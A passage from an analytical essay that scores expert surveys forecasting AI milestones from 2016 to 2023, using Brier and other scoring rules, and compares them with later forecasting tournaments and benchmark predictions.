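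Still, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is hard to reconcile with a date in the 2060s, even if the true share is half as large. The milestone hasn't been met, and its forecast date is still decades away. The 2023 panel was right to bring that date forward by about two decades, and probably should have moved it further.

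## How the forecasts moved from one survey to the next

When a later panel gave a different date for one of the 32 repeated tasks, researchers may have learned something in the meantime, or the first panel may have given its date little thought.

### From 2016 to 2022

In Asterisk, Alexander compared the two panels' median answers for 32 tasks. Over those six years, the typical date moved three years later. In his figures, 27 dates moved later, poker's by the most (eight years), and five moved earlier. Three of those five (publishable theorems, the Putnam contest and bestselling fiction) moved earlier by 14 to 29 years, which lowers the average delay across all 32 tasks to about one year. The other 29 dates moved later by 3.3 years on average.

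Grace and colleagues found much the same using aggregate dates. Of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 results, 15 had moved later and three earlier. They don't explain why they compared only 18 of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey, but they probably used the published paper on that survey. According to a blog post by Grace (2017), the paper included 18 of the tasks, and AI Impacts later posted results for the other 14 on its website. Leaving out those 14 hardly matters, since 83% of the 18 tasks moved later, compared with 84% of Alexander's 32.

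Over the same period, the panel moved its forecasts for most of the narrow tasks later. But the year by which it gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task moved slightly earlier, from 2061 to 2060.

### Was the 2016 panel accurate?

Alexander's article is mainly about a contrast between an impressive panel and a poor one. He writes that the 2016 panel got six milestones too early and six too late, with no consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism. His own table doesn't quite show that. Six milestones did arrive before their forecast dates, and two (poker and the school essay) arrived in the forecast year. But at least seven were late:

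- AI had not managed telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry or half of the Atari games, although their dates had passed.
- It had sorted long lists and answered factoid questions, each a year after the forecast.

The total would be eight if it included grouping images, which came half a year late, and nine if it also included translation, which was forecast for 2023 and which he marks as unmet.

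Alexander graded the milestones in 2023, when 21 of the 32 forecast dates were still in the future. Those 21 could only count as early or not count at all, so equal numbers of early and late milestones would not show that the panel was accurate. The 11 whose dates had arrived are a better test, because AI should have met about half of them on time if the forecasts were accurate. On his grading, AI had met five of the 11, but only two by the forecast date.

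The 2016 panel's forecasts look much more accurate under generous grading, so its reputation for accuracy depends on how strictly a grader reads the wording. If a close substitute is enough, seven of the 11 tasks were achieved early or on time, answering factoid questions was achieved late, and only telephone banking, laundry and Angry Birds remain unmet. By late 2026, all three unmet tasks had passed the dates by which the panel gave them a 90% chance of success.

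### Was the 2022 panel worse?

Alexander found that nine milestones arrived earlier than the 2022 panel expected and none arrived late. No forecast could have been late in 2023, because the earliest date the panel gave was 2024, for Angry Birds.

His other evidence is stronger. Eight of the nine milestones were met before the date by which the panel gave them even a 10% chance. AI had already met three of them when the panel answered. Pluribus had beaten poker professionals in 2019, and by his grading AI had grouped unfamiliar images and written simple Python by 2021. The panel's date was 2027 for poker and 2025 for the other two.

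Alexander credits ChatGPT with five more. It came out four months after the survey closed, and the panel's median answers for these tasks were:

- sorting long lists: five years
- factoid questions: four and a half years
- open-ended questions: five years
- questions with no settled answer: ten years
- explaining a machine's moves in a game: nine years

Four of these five gradings are doubtful, because on a strict reading ChatGPT met only the milestone about questions with no settled answer. But the 2022 panel expected that milestone to take the longest of the five, so its forecast was still too late under strict grading.

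Alexander also found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the order in which the panel expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did. That estimate is very uncertain because there were so few successes to rank.

### A comfortable distance from the present

Alexander explains the contrast by analogy with Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that people always seem to predict transformative AI about 30 years ahead. Thirty years is near enough to be interesting and far enough that nobody will ask for details. Alexander suggests that researchers answered the survey similarly. A person who thinks a task is hard but possible might say "six years" to sound supportive without sounding naive, and would say the same in any year. If AI managed the task in 2023, the people who answered in 2016 would look prescient and those who answered in 2022 would look foolish,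 even though both groups used the same rule.

Some evidence suggests that respondents made up their answers on the spot. The organisers designed the 2016 survey to take 12 minutes and estimated that the 2023 one took a median of 16. In 2016 the panel's dates for automating every task and every job were 77 years apart, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Alexander compares this to a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve. Only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part in 2016, so any rule the two panels shared must be common among researchers rather than a habit of particular people.

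Under his theory, the number of years to a 50% chance should stay the same from one survey to the next. The table below groups the tasks by their median answer in 2016. The figures in the 2022 column are the dates in Asterisk minus 2022.

| Median answer in 2016 | Number of tasks | Average in 2016 (years) | Average in 2022 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 years | 9 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 7 to 8.5 years | 4 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
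| 10 years | 15 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| 20 to 50 years | 4 | 33.8 | 10.0 |

The theory fits the nearest tasks well but fails for the most distant ones. The 2022 panel gave no median answer longer than 15 years, although Alexander writes that it, like the 2016 panel, put the hard-sounding tasks about 50 years away.

The 15 tasks in the ten-year group are harder to interpret. The 2022 panel forecast about six years, compared with four if the dates had stayed fixed and ten if the distance had stayed fixed. Alexander describes the overall pattern as roughly halfway between dates that never change without new information and distances that never change. But six years without success is itself new information, and it should move a date later.

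The 2016 answers show by how much. For seven tasks, including LEGO and reading aloud, the median answers were 5, 10 and 15 years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Drawing straight lines between these points gives an 18% chance of success within six years. A forecaster who learned only that the task was still undone in 2022 would drop that 18% and look for the middle of the remaining 82%:

18% + (82% / 2) = 59%

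The line reaches 59% after about

10 + 5 × (59 − 50) / (90 − 50) ≈ 11.1 years

This is about five years after the 2022 survey. The 2022 panel's median answer was exactly five years for four of the seven tasks, and six, nine and ten years for the other three. Much of the slip in this group is therefore what we would expect from a sensible forecaster, although the calculation treats a panel's medians as one person's beliefs.

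The panel's forecasts look worse by the same calculation on tasks whose forecast dates had recently passed. For telephone banking, laundry and half of the Atari games, the calculation gives about two and a half more years, but the 2022 panel gave five for each. Alexander's explanation fits these tasks best. A tendency to answer in round numbers probably contributed too. Half of the 32 median answers in 2022 were exactly five years, and nearly half in 2016 were exactly ten.

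### Why date a task that AI has already done?

None of this explains why a panel would expect AI to reach a poker standard in 2027 that it had already reached in 2019. Alexander considers the possibility that respondents doubted the survey would ask about a task AI had already done, so they assumed they had misunderstood the question. This is a reasonable explanation, although a few people did answer zero.

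Alexander uses the ChatGPT tasks as a control group. AI hadn't done them when the panel answered, so these weren't trick questions, yet the panel predicted they would take about as long as any other hard task. This shows that the panel also underestimated AI progress on unsolved tasks. The poker answers may still have been wrong for a different reason, since a person could misjudge poker because the question seemed odd and ChatGPT because it was hard to foresee.

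Respondents in 2022 may also have read the wording strictly. Someone who took winning the World Series of Poker to mean winning at full tables, or in every kind of poker the series includes, could reasonably have thought it was still a few years away. But on that reading AI didn't meet the poker forecast in 2019 either, so poker no longer counts as one of the 2016 panel's best results, and the contrast between the panels weakens. Strict reading explains the forecast for grouping images less well, because the survey sets no standard for that task that the systems of 2021 clearly missed.

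Many respondents may not have known what AI could already do. Tasks were assigned at random, so a specialist in medical images might be asked about poker. But lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. By October 2023 nearly every AI researcher had heard of ChatGPT, and that year's panel still gave future dates for the school essay and simple Python code.

Part of the 2023 result comes from the survey's method. The organisers' dates for 2023 combine both forms of the question, including the fixed-years form, which asks how likely a milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years. A respondent who thinks AI can already write the essay can only answer 100% for all three periods, and someone who expects it in three years might answer the same. The curve fitted to these answers has to start from a probability of zero on the day of the survey, so the aggregate date for a finished task will always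 be in the future. This can't explain the 2022 poker date, which Alexander took from the fixed-probabilities form, where people could answer zero years.

Most respondents probably gave quick answers to questions outside their speciality, and being asked about the task probably led them to assume that AI had not yet done it. Asking them whether they knew about Pluribus would be the obvious way to separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have done so.

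### The 2019 survey and its returning respondents

The separate survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* helps test these explanations because some of its respondents had also taken part in 2016. In late 2019 its organisers contacted all 352 members of the first panel again. Only 84 replied, and the organisers could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. The combined forecast of these 49 for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2062 to 2076. A 14-year slip in about three years is far more than Platt's law predicts, but with so few people it could be chance.

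Only 41 of the returning respondents gave usable milestone forecasts, on the same tasks they had seen in 2016. If each person answered for about four tasks, each task got roughly five answers, too few to tell how any one forecast had changed.

The same survey also collected usable forecasts from 296 researchers who were new to it. They expected 13 of 18 milestones earlier than the 2016 panel had. The largest changes were for the Putnam contest (29 years earlier), bestselling fiction (25) and publishable theorems (12). The 2022 panel brought forward the same three. *Forecasting AI Progress* suggests that progress in language models may explain the change for fiction. Two separate samples made the same large revisions, which is good evidence that researchers were responding to events, at least for tasks they had thought were decades away.

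For the other tasks, most dates moved earlier between 2016 and 2019 but later between 2016 and 2022. The wording probably isn't the cause. In 2019 the organisers asked when a lab would have achieved a task and made it public, instead of when it would be feasible, which should make the dates later. AI Impacts notes that the organisers also reworded or altered many other questions.

The method of combining answers is a more likely explanation. Two numbers define each respondent's curve, and *Forecasting AI Progress* took the median of each number across respondents instead of averaging the curves. For the full set of Atari games, this puts the 2016 panel's date in late 2033, although the median answer was mid-2026. The organisers used the same method for both years, so their comparison is fair, but it isn't directly comparable with Alexander's or Grace and colleagues'.

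Atari is a similar case to ChatGPT. The 2019 respondents gave even odds of success by 2024, and DeepMind announced Agent57 five to six months after they answered. The 2022 panel then forecast the same task for 2027. If Agent57 counts as a success, AI achieved the task within months of the first survey, and the second asked about something AI had done two years earlier. The 2019 survey's organisers left out poker because AI had already reached that milestone.

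The forecasts looked better when judged by the total number of milestones met. The 2016 panel's answers implied that AI would meet about four of the milestones by January 2022, and the organisers counted two. The 2019 answers implied 1.65, and the organisers counted one. Neither difference was statistically significant because the uncertainty ranges were wide.

### From 2022 to 2023

Between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues found that the aggregate dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. That is a small change for these forecasts. They note in their preprint that minor changes to their code and data cleaning moved the 2022 date for machines outperforming people at every task from 2059 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Most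 of the 32 tasks were forecast to be only a few years away, so their dates had much less room to move earlier.

Grace and colleagues also tested each of the 32 tasks separately, using only answers to the fixed-probabilities question. The panels' answers differed significantly at the 5% level for seven of them.

| Task | Fall in the trimmed mean, 2022 to 2023 (years) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
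| Bestselling fiction | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 | 0.004 |
| Questions with no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 | 0.026 |
| 5 km race | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 | 0.036 |
| Transcription in noise | 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.4 | 0.012 |
| New language from films | 2.7 | 0.8 to 4.6 | 0.007 |
| Open-ended questions | 2.3 | 0.2 to 4.3 | 0.040 |
| Video from a new angle | 1.9 | 0.2 to 3.7 | 0.037 |

Anyone who runs 32 tests at the 5% level should expect one or two to look significant by chance. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests:

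0.05 / 32 ≈ 0.0016

None of the seven passes this threshold, since the smallest p-value is 0.0038. But seven is far more than the one or two expected by chance. If the tests were independent, seven or more would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. Some of the forecasts almost certainly did change, although the test can't show which.

Some of the falls in the table may be due to the passage of time. The test seems to compare the number of years until a task becomes feasible, not the calendar date. If so, a panel that predicted the same date both times would still show a fall of about 1.2 years, the time between the surveys. After subtracting 1.2 years, only bestselling fiction has an interval that excludes zero.

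The forecast time until AI could write a good high-school essay fell by 1.2 years, so the forecast date probably stayed the same, even though millions of pupils had gained access to a program that could write one between the two surveys. The forecast time for poker fell by only one year, although AI had mastered the game four years before the 2023 survey.

The researchers changed their forecasts more for fiction, where AI still had a long way to go, than for essays, where it had already reached the milestone. Their forecast for when AI could work out the equations of a virtual world may even have moved in the wrong direction. The expected wait rose by 3.5 years (p = 0.058), although a well-funded lab could probably have built such a system before the first survey.

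## Scoring the probabilities

A verdict of early or late ignores how sure the panel was. The 2016 panel gave a 10%, a 50% and a 90% date for every task, so its answers imply a probability at any later moment, and a grader can compare that probability with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each stated probability p and its outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

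Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

### Levermore's score

In February 2023, Levermore scored the forecasts for all 32 tasks at 5.5 years after the survey, using the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question. He left out the fixed-years question because its shortest period, ten years, had not ended.

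The panel had given only 10%, 50% and 90% dates for each task, so Levermore rounded the probabilities down. He counted tasks between their 10% and 50% dates as 10%, and tasks between their 50% and 90% dates as 50%. He also counted the few tasks that had not reached their 10% dates as 10%.

| Rounded probability | Tasks | Met, by his verdicts | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
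| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 (poker) | 1 | 0.01 |

The total is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.2125, which matches the 0.21 he published.

Levermore judged that AI had met ten tasks, with a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15 because the grading was subjective. He estimated by eye that the panel had expected about nine. Interpolating linearly between the panel's dates for each task and adding up the probabilities at 5.5 years gives 9.2, close to his estimate. He concluded that the experts had been "in general pretty accurate".

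### The panel against a flat guess

Whether 0.21 is a good score depends on what somebody who knew nothing about AI would have got on the same tasks.

| Forecast for each of the 32 tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 10%, 50% or 90%, picked at random | 0.36 |
| Any number from 0% to 100%, picked at random | 0.33 |
| 10% for every task | 0.26 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |
| 31% for every task (the share that came true) | 0.215 |
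| The 2016 panel | 0.2125 |

The panel clearly beat the random forecasters, but it beat the flat guess of 31% by only about 0.002. The 31% guess relies on hindsight, since nobody knew in 2016 that AI would achieve ten of the 32 tasks. This makes little difference, because a flat guess of 28%, or nine tasks, gets almost the same score, 0.216. The panel therefore had a good idea of how many tasks AI would manage in that time, but very little idea of which ones.

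A standard way of splitting the Brier score shows the same thing:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities were from the shares that came true. AI met a quarter of the tasks in the 10% group, for example. Resolution measures how far the groups differed from one another, so a forecaster earns it by giving high probabilities to the tasks that happen and low ones to those that don't. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share that came true and is the same for every forecaster. For the 2016 panel the split is

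0.2125 ≈ 0.018 − 0.021 + 0.215

The small gain from resolution almost exactly cancels the small loss from calibration error. Poker accounts for 72% of the resolution, because it was the only task in the 90% group and AI achieved it. On the other 31 tasks, the panel scores 0.219, which is worse than the 0.206 for a flat guess. Asterisk introduces the 352 respondents as the people who predicted the AI revolution, but these scores offer little support for that description beyond the poker forecast.

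### Stretched, shortened and shuffled dates

Levermore had no other forecasters to compare with the panel, so he created some by changing the panel's dates. Anyone can repeat the exercise using the published rule and dates, but the results differ somewhat from his.

| Change to every date | Levermore's score | Score from the rule as he states it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 (0.26 in his summary) | 0.24 |
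| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| None | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Levermore's higher scores for the later dates seem to come from giving tasks that hadn't reached their 10% date a probability of 0% instead of 10%, which reproduces both figures. The reason for the gap on the sooner dates isn't clear. The panel's own dates score best in both columns, so in early 2023 the panel looked neither too hopeful nor too cautious overall. But the penalty for being wrong by half is smaller than Levermore reported, and with 32 tasks, changing a few verdicts could erase it.

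For the last test he assigned the same forecasts to the tasks at random. His one shuffle scored 0.31, compared with the panel's 0.21, and he took the difference as slight evidence that the panel knew which areas would progress fastest. One shuffle is a poor test because its score depends on chance. The average over all possible shuffles is 0.267, and about one in six does as badly as his. About one in nine does at least as well as the panel. The panel's ordering of the tasks was probably better than chance, but the evidence is weaker than scientists normally accept.

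### One essay

Levermore marked the school essay as unmet because he could find no report of a ChatGPT essay that had earned high marks. If he had counted it as met, its squared gap would have risen from 0.01 to 0.81 and the whole score to

(6.80 + 0.80) / 32 = 0.2375

A flat guess would then score 0.226, so the panel would lose to it.

An earlier change of verdict had raised the score in the same way. The first version of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* gave the panel 0.19, which rose to 0.21 after Levermore revised his verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining a machine's moves. The whole increase came from the explanation task, which the panel had given a 10% chance. The panel had given StarCraft 50%, so changing that verdict could not affect the score.

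Rounding partly causes these jumps. Levermore thought rounding made the panel's score worse than it should have been. If the probabilities are instead interpolated linearly between the dates, the panel scores 0.216 on his verdicts, slightly worse than with rounding, mainly because Angry Birds gets a probability of 80% instead of 50%. But the essay gets 38%, so changing that verdict adds only 0.0075 to the score.

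### The score at ten years

By the summer of 2026 rounding mattered much less, because for 24 of the 32 tasks one of the panel's three dates fell exactly ten years after the survey. The same rule now puts nine tasks at 90%, 19 at 50% and four at 10%, so the panel expected

9 × 0.9 + 19 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 18 tasks

| Probability at ten years | Tasks | Met, strict reading | Met, generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
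| 90% | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 50% | 19 | 9 | 15 |
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 32 | 12 | 22 |

The expected 18 lies between the two counts, but the scores are not good:

Strict: (2 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.81 + 19 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.3525

Generous: (6 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 19 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.2525

Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, much better than the panel on the strict reading and about the same on the generous one. The best single probability for every question, chosen with hindsight, would have scored 0.234 on the strict reading and 0.215 on the generous one.

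The 19 tasks at 50% add the same amount to the score whether or not AI met them, so only the other 13 can change the score. The panel did worst on the tasks it was most confident about. On the strict reading, AI met 22% of the tasks at 90% and 47% of the tasks at 50%. On the generous reading, it met 67% and 79%, so it still met the 90% tasks less often. The 0.1 difference between the strict and generous scores comes entirely from four tasks in the 90% group: StarCraft, half of the Atari games, sorting long lists and factoid questions.

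On the generous reading, AI met three more tasks in the autumn of 2026, too late for the ten-year mark: playing an unfamiliar game, proving publishable theorems and composing a Top 40 song. A grader who thinks a lab could have done them a few months earlier would count them too. The panel gave two of the three a 50% chance, which scores the same whether or not the task is met, so only the theorems change the score, raising it from 0.2525 to 0.2775. A rich lab could probably have won at Angry Birds had it tried, and counting only that extra task lowers the score from 0.2525 to 0.2275. That is close to the panel's best case, but it is still worse than giving every task a probability equal to the share that came true.

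The panel's record varies a lot by type of task.

| Group | Tasks | Expected | Met (strict / generous) | Brier score (strict / generous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 3 | 1.9 | 2 / 3 | 0.17 / 0.17 |
| Questions and essays | 4 | 2.4 | 3 / 4 | 0.39 / 0.19 |
| Translation, speech and telephone | 6 | 3.0 | 2 / 4 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| Code | 2 | 1.4 | 1 / 2 | 0.53 / 0.13 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 0.7 | 2 / 2 | 0.36 / 0.36 |
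| Songs and fiction | 3 | 1.1 | 0 / 1 | 0.17 / 0.17 |
| Games | 8 | 5.6 | 1 / 5 | 0.43 / 0.23 |
| Physical tasks | 3 | 1.9 | 1 / 1 | 0.44 / 0.44 |

Most groups are so small that one task largely determines the score. Code scores badly on the strict reading only because of sorting, and physical tasks score badly because of laundry. Games are the largest group and account for 3.44 of the 11.28 total on the strict reading. Mathematics is the only group where AI exceeded the panel's expectation by more than one task on both readings.

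### The half of the panel that answered by year

The fixed-years question, which the other half of the panel answered, can also be scored at the ten-year mark. AI Impacts published the median probability that each task would be feasible within ten years, so the forecasts need no rounding or interpolation. These medians add up to 12.9 expected tasks.

| Forecast | Tasks expected | Score, strict (12 met) | Score, generous (22 met) |
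|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities answers | 18 | 0.353 | 0.253 |
| Fixed-years answers | 12.9 | 0.264 | 0.293 |
| 50% for every task | 16 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Flat guess at the share that came true | 12 or 22 | 0.234 | 0.215 |

On the strict reading, the fixed-years half expected AI to meet almost exactly the right number of tasks, but it still scored worse than answering 50% for every task would have. Its median probability averaged 42% for the tasks that AI met and 39% for those it didn't, so it too barely distinguished between them. Its two worst forecasts were 5% for the Putnam contest, which AI won, and 90% for Angry Birds, where AI fell short.

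These scores don't settle which form of the question gives better forecasts. The more cautious half does better if the grader is strict, and the bolder half does better if the grader is generous, so the winner depends mostly on which reading one prefers.

### Thirty-two tasks are not 32 tests

The calculations so far treat the 32 tasks as independent tests of the panel. If they were independent, some of the results would count heavily against the panel. When nine independent events each have a 90% chance, the probability that only two happen is about three in a million, and the probability that six or fewer happen is about 5%. When 19 independent events each have a 50% chance, the probability that 15 or more happen is about 1%.

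But the tasks are not independent, because one invention can achieve several of them. Five of Levermore's ten successes depend on language models: simple Python code, the three kinds of question, and explaining a machine's moves. Suppose that language models had developed a few years later and those five tasks had still been undone in February 2023. The panel's answers would be the same, but its score would be

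(6.80 − 4 × 0.80) / 32 = 0.1125

The fifth task, factoid questions, stood at 50% and makes no difference to the score. One development, language models, therefore moved the panel's score from 0.11 to 0.21. Treating 0.21 as the result of 32 separate judgements counts the panel's failure to foresee language models four times.

On the strict reading, language models account for at least six of the 12 successes at the ten-year mark: answering two kinds of question, writing an essay, writing Python code, translating, and working out the equations of a virtual world. The failures also have common causes. Labs lost interest in games after 2019, which affected StarCraft and Angry Birds, and a shortage of robot training data held back laundry and LEGO.

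Statisticians describe this loss with an effective sample size. If every pair of n tasks has the same correlation ρ, then for estimating an average they are worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent tasks. Nobody has estimated ρ for the survey's tasks. A modest value of 0.2 would make the 32 tasks worth between four and five, and nobody would judge a forecaster on four or five questions.

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) name a lack of resolved forecasts for calibration as one of the field's main weaknesses. The survey's tasks help, but less than their number suggests.

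### Better ways to score

A score taken on one day also ignores timing. At the ten-year mark, a task that AI met in 2017 counts the same as one it met in May 2026. A better method scores the forecast every year and averages the results. Statisticians call the continuous version the continuous ranked probability score. The examples below assume that the probability rises in a straight line between the 2016 panel's dates and stays at 90% after the last one. They use the strict verdicts.

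| Task | Met | Score at ten years only | Average of ten yearly scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | July 2019 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| School essay | March 2023 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Putnam contest | December 2025 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Angry Birds | not yet | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The method can score unmet tasks without guessing when AI will meet them. Each year without a win at Angry Birds adds another 0.81, and if a program wins next year, the yearly addition drops to 0.01. The drawback is that the panel's worst forecast, in the Putnam row, scores as one of its best. The panel was right for nine years that AI would not yet match the best entrants and has been badly wrong at only one yearly check. The penalty would take another decade or so to build up, because the panel's probability stays low into the 2040s. A grader therefore needs to look at both columns.

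Another option is the logarithmic score, which is a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a task is still undone, p is the probability they gave that it would not be done by now. This score penalizes people who were nearly certain and wrong more heavily than the Brier score does. A respondent who gave a task a 90% chance of being done by today gets a penalty of −ln(0.10) ≈ 2.3 if it hasn't been done.

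The log score is risky with the survey's fitted curves because some of them fit badly. Adamczewski found one that turned a respondent's 90% into 99.98%. If the event didn't happen, that respondent's log penalty would be −ln(0.0002) ≈ 8.5, for a certainty they never expressed. The Brier penalty would rise only from 0.81 to almost 1. Adamczewski attributes the bad fits to the fitting method, which treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. His own curves avoid this problem, so they would be the right ones to score.

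Whatever the scoring rule, grading each respondent separately would be more informative than grading the medians, because a median can look well calibrated even when half the panel was far too early and the other half far too late. Separate grades still couldn't show whether anyone in 2016 was a consistently good forecaster, because each person answered for only four tasks, which is far too few to tell skill from luck.

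### How other forecasters did

The panel is hard to compare with other people because hardly anyone else made forecasts for the same tasks in 2016. The closest comparisons are with later forecasts on similar subjects.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place between June and October 2022, about when the second survey was running. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them subject experts and the rest superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The organisers' results, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, show how much both groups underestimated AI:

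| AI outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

On the olympiad question, the experts' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95. Both groups were forecasting six years after the 2016 panel but did about as badly, since that panel's forecast for the Putnam contest scores 0.87 with straight-line interpolation. The 2022 survey panel did much better. Its median respondent, surveyed the same summer as the olympiad forecasters, gave an even chance that AI would match the best Putnam entrants by 2027, which is a harder standard than an olympiad gold.

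Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Both rules do well when most questions concern rare events or slow-moving quantities, as many of these did. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, by about one standard deviation. The survey scores above already use medians, and the panel still roughly tied with a flat guess.

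Forecasters have done better when predicting one year ahead. At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected very rapid progress, to predict results for the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
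| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, and the forecasters also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Some of them gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it. They did worse on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the ranges included the result.

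The survey also had three yes-or-no questions with clear outcomes, which allow a rough comparison with the 2016 panel. They asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, in chemical and biological weapons, and in autonomy. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%. All three ratings went up, giving a Brier score of 0.26, no better than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. However, three ratings by one company are even less independent than the survey's tasks.

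A benchmark score one year ahead is much easier to predict than a first success ten years ahead. The 2025 forecasters had a starting score and usually a trend, while the 2016 forecasters had no trend for folding laundry. The 2025 forecasters also got helpful new information while the survey was open, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, up from 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. Epoch AI also notes that results on the five benchmarks are strongly correlated, so accurate forecasts on all five may reflect a single good forecast of how capable the models would become.

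AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who expected machines to match humans by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. Similarly, participants' accuracy on the tournament's near-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks.

Forecasters have continued to guess low even with better data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions of METR's "time horizon" at the end of 2026. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the best AI model completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for December was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that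 reached 3.1 hours.
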